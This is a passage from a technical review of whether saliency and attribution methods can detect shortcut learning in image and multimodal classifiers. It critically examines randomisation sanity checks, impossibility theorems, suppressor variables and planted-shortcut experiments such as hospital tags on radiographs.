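A map can stay the same after randomisation even when the attribution method works. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit image contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network probably will too, so similar maps provide little evidence about the attribution method.

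They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random one would respond to. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one.

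Yona and Greenfeld mostly support this with example maps. But a radiograph with a tag and a lesion is more like these two-object images than like a lone digit, so their tasks may be the fairer test for shortcut detection. The earlier result still matters for statistics computed on ordinary photographs, where erasing everything the network had learned barely changed the Guided Backpropagation maps.

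Randomising from the top down also leaves more of the model intact than one might expect. Binder, Weber and colleagues note in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that upper layers, random or not, cannot respond to a feature if the lower layers do not. When they randomised the upper part of an image network, the lake and grass in the photographs remained irrelevant in the attribution maps, and the outline of a fish remained visible. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising one layer can leave the class scores strongly correlated with their old values, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

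They also prove that large activations tend to keep dominating the output. Suppose a strong group and a weak group, each with the same number of units, feed into a neuron through random weights, and the strong group's activations are at least ten times the weak group's. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, their formula puts the chance that the weak group's total contribution is larger at no more than about 3%.

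The same team compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which they replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and recorded how the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in the occlusion test, although Guided Backpropagation did worse than both under randomisation. Noisy maps also score well under randomisation, so the team recommends using that test only to check whether a method responds to the model, not to rank the methods that pass.

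But noise may explain only a little of the difference between methods. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) averaged maps over 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and randomised the network's layers from the bottom up. The largest gap in structural similarity between attribution methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

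The choice of similarity measure is still a problem in recent work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new image model and reports greater similarity when it is measured by ordinary (Pearson) correlation than by rank correlation.

### A limit on complete and linear methods

Passing a randomisation test is a low bar, and some popular methods provably cannot guarantee much more. The proof, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. It is linear if the map of a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

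The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, a complete and linear method can fail to improve on random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues list identifying spurious features among the affected tasks.

A model with one input is enough to see how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be $x=1$, and compare

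$$f(x)=x\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=2x-4\max(0,\,x-0.75)$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$. A rule that uses only the score must flag both models with the same probability, so it can't distinguish them better than random guessing. The same ambiguity arises with more inputs when a model adds up separate functions of each one, because Integrated Gradients scores each input by the change in its own function.

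This limitation also applies to attribution statistics because they are computed from the map alone. Two models with identical maps therefore have the same entropy and Gini index.

The theorem shows what can happen within a class of models, but not how often it happens in networks people train. A statistic could still correlate with shortcut reliance among those networks. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. At $x=1$ the gradient is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, which separates the two models, although gradients can miss a model's reliance on a feature when the model is very confident.

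The theorem also doesn't limit direct tests of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that, for a concretely defined task, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform complex attribution methods. Here one extra evaluation at $x=1.05$ distinguishes the two models, since $f$ gives 1.05 and $g$ gives 0.9. The equivalent for a radiograph is to swap the markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did. But someone must already suspect the marker to try this, and a label-free warning is supposed to help before anyone does.

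Attribution methods also make errors on tasks with known logic. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used datasets built from operations such as AND and OR, and included inputs that had no bearing on the answer. In earlier work on such data, they had found that every method they analysed missed needed information in some scenarios, and that many gave the irrelevant inputs scores above zero. Part of the difficulty is that one score per input cannot express how inputs combine. If the answer is "yes" whenever A or B is true, and both are true, a map could reasonably credit A, B or both. Its entropy would be 0 if it credited only one of them and $\ln 2$ if it credited both equally.

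### Suppressor variables

A model can have good reason to use a feature that is unrelated to the label. Let $y$ be +1 for patients with a disease and −1 for those without. Suppose the exposure $e$ varies from one radiograph to the next, independently of the disease. The brightness of the lung is $x_1=y+e$, and the brightness of an empty corner of the film is $x_2=e$. Then the linear model

$$f(x)=x_1-x_2=y$$

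is right every time. The corner alone says nothing about the disease, but the model needs it to subtract the exposure. If $e$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, a model that used only the sign of $x_1$ would be right about 63% of the time.

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another feature. The gradient map is $(1,-1)$, so the corner gets half of the attribution in absolute value. For a sick patient with $e=3$, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the lung 4 and the corner −3, so the corner's share of the absolute total is 43%. The corner does not predict the label even in the training data, so it is not a shortcut, but someone who saw this map would probably suspect one.

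Changing the input also flags the corner. Setting $x_2$ to zero moves the output from 1 to 4, which correctly shows that the model uses it. Ordinary task labels are more helpful here because they show that $x_2$ is uncorrelated with $y$. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature salience* that researchers can combine a model with one-feature tests like this correlation check to separate suppressors from informative features. This would not separate a tag from a lesion, because both correlate with the label in training.

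They also warn against "correcting" a model that uses a suppressor, because this may lower its accuracy. But relying on a suppressor can still be harmful. If another hospital crops its films so that the corner is always black, $x_2$ is always 0 and the example model's accuracy falls to 63%. Attribution to the corner would then be a useful warning that the model can fail under shift, even though it has not learned a shortcut.

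### Salience and informativeness

Clark and colleagues also tested experimentally whether attribution follows informative features in practice. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs, varying which images had a pale, translucent watermark. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, and in the third version none did. For each version they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random starts on each of five data splits.

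Networks trained on the confounded version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on confounded test images, but 0.79 on balanced ones and 0.86 on images without watermarks. Networks trained on the balanced version had an AUROC of about 0.89 on all three.

The team then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods. These were Integrated Gradients, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients between a baseline and noisy versions of the image, and Deconvolution, which passes only positive signals back through the network. For each map they computed the relative importance of the watermarked area:

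$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\text{mean absolute attribution in the watermarked area}}{\text{mean absolute attribution in the whole image}}$$

For all three kinds of network, RIW was around 1 for images without the watermark and around 2 for images with it. If the maps mainly reflected what the networks had learned, RIW should have been much higher for the confounded networks. The table gives the percentage of the variation in RIW that each factor explained. The watermark column pools all three training versions, and the other two columns each compare two of them.

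| Attribution method | Watermark in the test image or not | Confounded or balanced training | Balanced or watermark-free training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 33% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 13% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 13% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 10% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 17% |

For comparison, the watermark explained 39% of the variation when the team replaced the maps with the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no model, and 51% when they used the raw pixel values as the map. The highest RIW came from networks trained without watermarks. Placing the watermark at random positions gave equivalent results.

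To separate brightness from edges, the team repeated the experiment using inverted colour encoding (1 for dark, 0 for bright). The pictures were the same and the networks were about as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered RIW instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients behaved the same way for the confounded and balanced networks, as expected, because the bright watermark was now close to the method's baseline of zero. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave watermarked areas more attribution, which suggests they respond more to edges.

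Another experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images. When lightness was correlated with class in the training data, AUROC fell from 0.97 on confounded test images to 0.64 on balanced ones. Yet for every method except Deconvolution, the share of attribution on the lightness channel increased with the brightness of the test image, regardless of how the network had been trained.

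Clark and colleagues conclude that salience drives attribution far more than anything the model has learned. I am a little more cautious, if only because a watermark can affect a network's output without being informative.

For networks trained without watermarks, AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on the balanced version, which included watermarks, so some of the attribution to the watermarks there was probably justified. Networks trained on the balanced version may also have used the watermark as a suppressor. Comparing RIW with how much the watermark changed each network's output would show how much of the attribution was justified.

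This objection has less force for the comparison between confounded and balanced networks, which matters most to a shortcut warning. The confounded networks lost 0.13 of AUROC when the watermark no longer correlated with the class, and the balanced networks lost nothing, but this difference in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in RIW. RIW was still consistently higher in the confounded networks ($p<10^{-16}$ over 1,440 test images). An average over many images could therefore reveal the shortcut to someone who had a balanced network for comparison, but on a single image the effect of the watermark's appearance would obscure the difference.

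The experiments used one type of small network and each method's default settings, so other architectures or better-chosen baselines might give better results. The results also cast some doubt on earlier successes, such as the discovery of a photographer's watermark in horse images, because a visible watermark may stand out in a map whether or not the model relies on it.

### Gradient scores for the parts of a transformer

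Researchers also use gradients to score parts of a model instead of parts of its input. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared such scores with the effect of removing each part. Ye trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had 20 components, with four attention heads and one feed-forward block in each of its four layers. The training lists had three to seven numbers, and the test lists had eight to eleven.

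A component's gradient score was the average size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights. Its causal importance was the drop in accuracy when Ye replaced its output with the average. On reversal, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.72 over nine training runs. On sorting, it averaged 0.27 over ten runs and ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

With only 20 components, a correlation of −0.18 could easily arise by chance, so the scores in that run were closer to unrelated than reversed. A preliminary check with a different intervention gave −0.445 on one run. The reversals are clearer for particular components in the sorting models, where second-layer heads tended to have large gradients but little individual effect, and last-layer heads tended to have small gradients but a large effect.

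Redundancy seems to be the main reason. Removing one of the overvalued components from a sorting model lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, which overstates the difference because the 3.1 points are for one component. Ye classed 35 attention heads as overvalued across the ten sorting runs, an average of 3.5 per run. If the joint test removed all the overvalued heads in a run, their individual effects would add up to about 11 points, and the actual loss was about four times that.

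So these components did matter as a group, as the gradient scores indicated, but they looked dispensable when removed one at a time. Leave-one-out attribution can likewise give low scores to two redundant cues in the input.

Ye's result may not hold for large pre-trained models, which the study did not test. The gradient scores also measure sensitivity to changes in the weights rather than contribution to one output, so the finding does not transfer directly to methods such as Integrated Gradients.

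### Computing the statistic on a randomised network

This suggests a way to check any attribution statistic with little compute and no labels. We can compute the statistic on a set of images with the trained network, then randomise all the weights and recompute it on the same images, preferably for several random draws. If the values barely change, the statistic mostly describes the images or the attribution method.

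Randomizing the weights might raise the entropy of every map but leave the same images with the lowest entropy, so the order of the images is worth checking as well as the average entropy. If the order stayed the same, entropy would be ranking images by their appearance, and a warning that used this ranking to flag single predictions would have little to do with the model.

Hedström and colleagues ran a check of this kind for one statistic, although their aim was to grade attribution methods and not to detect shortcuts. They measured the relative rise in a map's entropy after full randomisation,

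$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $\xi(e)$ is the entropy of the original map and $\xi(\hat e)$ that of the map from the random network. They tested ten attribution methods on two ImageNet networks and two smaller ones. Even with every weight random, no method's entropy reached the level of a purely random map, and no method did best on every task.

However, the entropy that Hedström and colleagues use differs from attribution entropy. They sort a map's values into bins and compute the entropy of the bin counts, which measures how varied the values are. A flat map has only one value, so it gets the lowest possible score, 0, whereas its attribution entropy is the highest possible. For the 100-cell maps from earlier, with bins that separate the high cells from the low ones, map A scores 0.17 and map C scores 0.67. Their results therefore don't test attribution entropy, and the Gini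 index and the stability measures would also need their own tests.

A statistic that passes this check may still be useless for finding shortcuts, because a network that relies on the tag and one that relies on the lesion both differ from a network with random weights. A network trained on shuffled labels is a stricter comparison because it has at least learned something. To test whether a statistic responds to the shortcut itself, researchers need networks that differ only in how much they rely on it. The practical way to get them is to plant the shortcut in the training data.

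## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers plant a shortcut by adding a cue, such as a tag on radiographs or a name in film reviews, to the training examples of one class and training a network on them. They then know which networks rely on the cue and where it is in each example. These experiments compare networks that have both learned the task but differ in whether they use the shortcut, whereas randomisation tests compare a trained network with one that has learned nothing useful.

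*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images in which they had pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate at telling sky from bamboo in pictures with no animal in them. Yet people who saw its attribution maps rejected it less firmly than they rejected networks with other faults.

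### Confirming that a network uses the shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied the harder case where the person checking the model doesn't know what the shortcut might be. They planted three signals: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal marked a single class. In the hand radiographs, for example, the tag appeared on every image labelled "pre-puberty".

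The experiments used three datasets. One had 12,282 training radiographs of hands, sorted into five stages of bone development, and another had 5,778 training radiographs of knees, sorted into five grades of arthritis. The third had photographs of ten dog breeds. The models were a small convolutional network and a larger standard one (ResNet-50), trained with five random starts for each condition.

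Planting a signal does not guarantee that a network will use it, so they measured reliance with a "spurious score". For a signal $c$ that marks class $j$, let $\hat y(x)$ be the network's prediction for an image without the signal, and $\hat y(x+c)$ its prediction after they add the signal. Then

$$\mathrm{score}=P\big(\hat y(x+c)=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\big)$$

A score of 0.9 for the tag means that adding the tag changes the network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90% of the images it had put in other classes. The team called a network a spurious model if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and a normal model if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

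### Similarity scores for the tag and the blur

The team compared attribution maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They computed three main measures:

- Known-signal detection is the similarity between a spurious model's map of an image with the signal and an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High values are good.
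- Cause for concern is the similarity between the maps of a spurious model and a normal model on an image without the signal. If it is high, the spurious model's maps look ordinary and would alert nobody.
- False alarm is the similarity between the two models' maps on an image with the signal. If it is high, the normal model seems to use the signal too.

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the signal. The team reported it only for the tag. Each cell below gives values for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

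| Signal and attribution method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal model against ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, plain gradients | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 |
| Tag, SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 |
| Tag, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 |
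| Tag, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |
| Blur, plain gradients | 0.21 / 0.13 / 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.48 / 0.36 / 0.55 | – |
| Blur, SmoothGrad | 0.20 / 0.18 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.22 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.38 / 0.56 | – |
| Blur, Integrated Gradients | 0.19 / 0.17 / 0.31 | 0.24 / 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.47 / 0.33 / 0.47 | – |
| Blur, Guided Backpropagation | 0.13 / 0.31 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.58 / 0.73 | – |

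For the stripes, the paper gives only the similarity to the ideal map on hand radiographs, which ranged from 0.59 with Integrated Gradients to 0.89 with Guided Backpropagation. (A companion table for the blur gives 0.49 to 0.92, far above the values here, and does not define its measure. The stripe figures come from the same set of tables, so they may not be comparable either.)

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues conclude that attribution methods can find a visible signal if the user knows what to look for, but do poorly on the blur even then. The last column shows that the result for the tag is also weaker than it seems. Averaged over all methods and datasets, the similarity to the ideal map of the tag is 0.68 for a spurious model's maps and 0.60 for a normal model's. For plain gradients on dogs, the normal model scores higher than the spurious one, at 0.76 against 0.71. So a map that highlights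 the tag is little evidence that the network relies on it. Clark and colleagues found much the same with their watermarks.

Guided Backpropagation has the highest values for the tag on every measure, including those where high values are bad. This fits its failure in the randomisation tests.

### Cause for concern as a test of label-free warnings

The cause-for-concern measure comes closest to testing a warning that needs no labels. Known-signal detection requires a mask of the tag, and the false-alarm measures require images with the tag added, so both can be used only if someone already knows the shortcut. Computing cause for concern requires only ordinary images and a second model.

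That second model is a trusted reference, though, and the team could only certify it as normal by testing it against the three signals. In another respect, the measure is harsher than practice, because a hospital's unlabelled films would normally include some with the tag, and those films might change a statistic even if nobody knew which ones they were.

The team interprets the tag results as showing that the maps would not reveal an unknown shortcut, but the results don't establish this. Except with Guided Backpropagation, cause for concern was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag, which is roughly weak similarity on the team's own scale. The spurious and normal models' maps of clean images therefore looked quite different. The team doesn't report how similar the maps are between two normal models trained from different random starts, though they could have computed this baseline because they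 trained five networks per condition. A baseline of about 0.37 would mean the shortcut had no measurable effect on the maps, whereas 0.8 would mean it had a large effect.

A demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) suggests that attribution maps on clean images can sometimes reveal a shortcut. A network learned to classify images with a white square in the corner as "automobile". On test images without the square, the Grad-CAM map still peaked at that spot 92% of the time, and the plain gradient map 56% of the time. Someone who noticed that the maps kept peaking in an empty corner could suspect a shortcut without having seen the square. But this is one toy network with a shortcut in a fixed place, and counting the peaks required knowing where the square had been in training.

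### Whether people notice the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts.

Some participants saw only the predictions. Others saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

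| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had been warned and had TCAV rejected the spurious model. TCAV needs the user to name the concept to test, so it can't help with a shortcut that nobody suspects.

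Without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious model 3, compared with 4 when participants saw only its predictions, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so those who saw the maps were still undecided about a classifier that a single added signal could fool more than 85% of the time.

### Training a classifier on the maps

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaces the human judge with a second neural network, because a person may overlook information that a map contains. The network sees one explanation at a time and guesses whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The explainer divergence score is the network's accuracy on models it has not seen, so 0.5 is chance level.

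The score's name comes from information theory. Let $P$ be the distribution of maps from spurious models and $Q$ the distribution of maps from normal models. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both, the lowest average loss it can reach, measured in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min}=1-\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between two distributions of maps instead of two single maps. At 0 nothing beats a coin flip, and at the maximum of 1 bit a perfect classifier exists. Real classifiers rarely get close to the minimum, so the team reports accuracy instead of the loss.

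They first showed why the older measures are hard to interpret. They made ideal heatmaps, in which all of a spurious model's attribution falls on a planted stripe, and useless heatmaps of pure noise. Cause for concern was nearly the same for both, at 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise. The classifier's accuracy was 0.823 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.512 for the noise.

A score of 0.996 for noise is odd, because Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had given the similarity of two random images as less than 0.00023. The likely explanation is scale, since any two maps score as similar if their values are tiny compared with the constants in the SSIM formula. The demonstration therefore shows that nobody can interpret an SSIM value without a baseline for the same kind of map, but it doesn't prove that the original team's values were meaningless.

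For the main experiment, Cardozo and colleagues used two datasets of computer-generated shapes, the flat dSprites and the rendered 3dshapes. As shortcuts, they planted a small square, a vertical stripe, or noise across the whole image. For each shortcut they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models, fitted the classifier on maps from 70 of each, and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. The table gives its accuracy with Integrated Gradients maps.

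| Dataset and shortcut | All test images | Shortcut's class, shortcut absent | Other classes, shortcut absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The surprising results are in the last column, where the images contain no shortcut and belong to classes that the shortcut never marked. The team could see nothing in the 3dshapes maps that showed which models were spurious, yet the classifier was almost always right.

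This is evidence that maps of clean images can contain traces of an unknown shortcut. But the classifier doesn't provide a label-free warning, because it was fitted to 140 models whose faults the team already knew. Those models also had the same shortcut as the test models, so whether a classifier fitted to models that rely on squares would recognise one that relies on stripes has not been tested.

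It is also unclear what the classifier detected. A network that learns an easy cue may have larger or smaller gradients everywhere, which could show in every map. Researchers could turn this side effect into a simple attribution statistic if other shortcuts also produced it, but if each shortcut had a different effect, they would need labelled examples of every one.

### Varying the strength of the shortcut

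Real networks often rely on a shortcut only partly. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reason* by varying how many training images contained the shortcut. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest radiographs, and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted occlusion to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images and none of the negative ones. The test images contained the shortcut in the same proportion, so performance on them rose with that proportion and was almost perfect at 100%.

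They replaced SSIM with two measures. The first, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the shortcut's pixels that rank in the top 10% of the image's pixels by attribution. The second is the correlation between an image's attribution maps with and without the shortcut. They computed both only on images where adding the shortcut changed the prediction, to be certain that the shortcut mattered.

SHAP did best of the five methods applied to a standard network. It was very good at finding the tag but poor at finding the thin lines, probably because it scores whole patches of an image, and a patch can cover a small tag completely. Guided Backpropagation had about the same sensitivity whether or not the network had trained on the shortcut. This fits the earlier results, in which it scored well on the known tag but also gave the most false alarms.

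Some apparent false alarms for the uncontaminated networks may be correct. The team expected a good method to have a sensitivity of 0 for these networks, because they never saw the shortcut in training. But the calculation uses only images where adding the shortcut changed the prediction. An occlusion, for example, can hide part of the heart and change a sound network's answer, and a faithful map should then highlight the occlusion.

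The most balanced results came from Attri-Net, a network that produces a map for each disease and then classifies the image from these maps alone. A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), shows that the network's summary map for an enlarged heart contained the readable text of a planted tag, "CXR-ROOM1", which was also faintly visible in the map for fluid in the lungs. A radiologist could spot the tag without knowing about it beforehand, but only because it was legible and stayed in one place.

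Sun and colleagues show that the choice of attribution method matters a great deal, so the original negative result may not hold for every method. But they test only known shortcuts. Measuring confounder sensitivity requires a mask of the shortcut, and measuring the correlation requires adding and removing it. They also observe that the sparsity of a method's maps affects which sizes and shapes of shortcut it can find. Concentration statistics could therefore mislead, because changing the attribution method would shift the entropy and the detection rate together.

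### Unusual reliance on image or text

Two papers from 2026 use statistics that can be computed without knowing where the shortcut is. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that take an image and a text together. Its method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, measures how much of a prediction comes from each input and flags predictions where the balance is unusual for that classifier.

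The method starts by searching for a small edit to the image and text that changes the predicted class. It then scores four combinations of original and edited inputs. Let $s_{11}$ be the log-odds of the original prediction for the original image and text, $s_{10}$ the value with only the text edited, $s_{01}$ the value with only the image edited, and $s_{00}$ the value with both edited. The contributions of the image and the text are

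$$c_{\text{image}}=s_{10}-s_{00},\qquad c_{\text{text}}=s_{01}-s_{00}$$

and the interaction between them is whatever remains of the total change, $s_{11}-s_{00}$, after subtracting both.

Suppose the four values are $s_{11}=3.5$, $s_{10}=3$, $s_{01}=-1.5$ and $s_{00}=-2$. Then the image contributes 5, the text 0.5 and the interaction 0, so the image accounts for 91% of the total.

To decide whether such a profile is unusual, the team standardised the three numbers and measured the distance to the 25th-nearest profile in a reference population. They treated a large distance as the warning sign, so the score does not depend on assuming whether relying on images or relying on text is worse.

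The experiments used two datasets with rare planted shortcuts. In the first, based on handwritten digits, a corner marker indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs, and a line of text naming a site indicated the class in another 2%. In the second, OpenI, which pairs chest radiographs with their reports, a hospital marker indicated "abnormal" in 6% of 2,182 studies. The AUROC for separating shortcut-driven predictions from clean ones was 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on OpenI.

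In the chest data, the image normally accounted for 19% of the attribution and the text for 72%. With the marker, the image's share rose to 78%. When the team flagged inputs in the most unusual 10% relative to the reference population, they caught every image shortcut in both datasets and 74% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

These results rest on very few inputs. Each group started with 15 candidates in the digit data and 10 in OpenI, and the team then removed shortcut cases where the classifier had not followed the shortcut. For the digits, the percentages are consistent with about 12 image-shortcut and 14 text-shortcut inputs, each explained three times. Zero false alarms among 10 clean radiographs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. For zero among 15 clean digits, the limit is 18%.

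The choice of cases also favours the method. The team kept cases where the classifier followed the shortcut despite the other evidence, such as a 7 it called a 0 because of the marker. When the marker and the digit agree, the prediction is right, and the profile may look more ordinary.

The reference population already contained shortcut cases, four of each type among 200 digit inputs and four among 100 OpenI inputs. This is realistic, since nobody could remove an unknown shortcut from a reference set. But the method depends on the shortcut being rare. With only four similar reference cases, the 25th-nearest profile must be clean, so a new shortcut case looks isolated. If 30 reference inputs used the same shortcut, the 25th-nearest profile could be one of them, and the new case would look typical.

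A larger neighbourhood would not fix this completely. Suppose 20% of the reference inputs use a shortcut and all of them look more unusual than any clean input. A new shortcut case could then fall anywhere within the most unusual 20%, so a 10% threshold would miss about half of them. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts can go undetected, and the metal token in the pneumonia study was a common shortcut.

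Another method, InterSHAP, also separates the image, text and interaction contributions, but it doesn't search for edits. With the same unusualness score applied to its output, it had an AUROC of 0.985 on the digits and 1.000 on OpenI. The edits were therefore not necessary for detection in these experiments, although they helped to locate the shortcut within the image. They take 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor.

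### Attribution to real concepts

A network that relies on a shortcut should rely less on everything else. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Hide and Seek* to test a method that measures attribution to concepts, such as smiling or blond hair. For each concept, a model that matches images with text finds 50 images that show the concept and locates the patches where it appears. The method hides those patches and records how far the predicted probability falls.

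The team planted a block of solid colour in a fixed position, with a different colour for each class. They trained a separate classifier for each contamination rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. They averaged the absolute attribution over a fixed list of real concepts that excluded the block. The list had 26 concepts for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and 103 for COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes.

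As the block became more common, the classifiers did worse on clean images and their average attribution to real concepts tended to fall. The correlation between the two was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. This is a correlation with clean accuracy according to the main text, but with the gap between clean and contaminated accuracy according to the table's caption. That gap also grows as the block becomes more common. For TCAV, the correlation was 0.27 on CelebA and −0.42 on COCO-Stuff. For another concept method, all three versions had negative correlations on COCO-Stuff, and one also had a negative correlation on CelebA, at −0.84.

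The paper mentions four contamination rates in one sentence and eleven in the caption, but only eleven fits the reported p-values. Eleven is still a small sample, especially because both quantities change with the contamination rate. Any statistic that falls steadily as the block spreads would show a high correlation, even if it could not identify a bad classifier among unrelated ones.

Low average attribution is a sensible warning sign of a shortcut, and finding it did not require labelled failures. But the method lacks a threshold, because nobody knows what a single trained network's average attribution would have been without the shortcut. A low value could also mean that the network is undertrained, or that the list of concepts leaves out those that matter for its task. The statistic is more useful for comparing versions of the same classifier, provided one of them is known to be sound.

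### How natural shortcuts differ

If a statistic fails to detect a planted tag that appears on every image of a class, it will probably miss weaker natural shortcuts too. Success is weaker evidence about natural shortcuts, because the tag may be unusually easy to detect.

Planted shortcuts are often close to all-or-nothing. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues compared networks that followed the signal more than 85% of the time with networks that followed it less than 10% of the time, leaving out intermediate cases such as a network that follows a cue 40% of the time. In the pneumonia study, by contrast, the hospital predicted the disease well but far from perfectly. Experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) confirm that networks learn a shortcut more easily when it correlates more strongly with the label, so the planted shortcuts with the strongest correlations probably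 produce the networks that rely on them most.

Natural data can also contain several shortcuts at once. The same paper describes a set of bird photographs in which the background was the known shortcut. Most of the birds were land birds, and a network could also use this imbalance as a shortcut. The measure in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* could not detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another. Removing a shortcut, planted or natural, produces a sound reference model only if the data contain no others.

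Planted shortcuts also differ from natural ones in location. A planted tag sits in a corner, away from the lungs, so an ideal map is easy to define. Defining one is much harder for a chest tube lying over the lung. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that natural shortcuts may also vary in position, accompany different core features or appear in only some of the images. Averaging maps over a whole dataset can then hide them.

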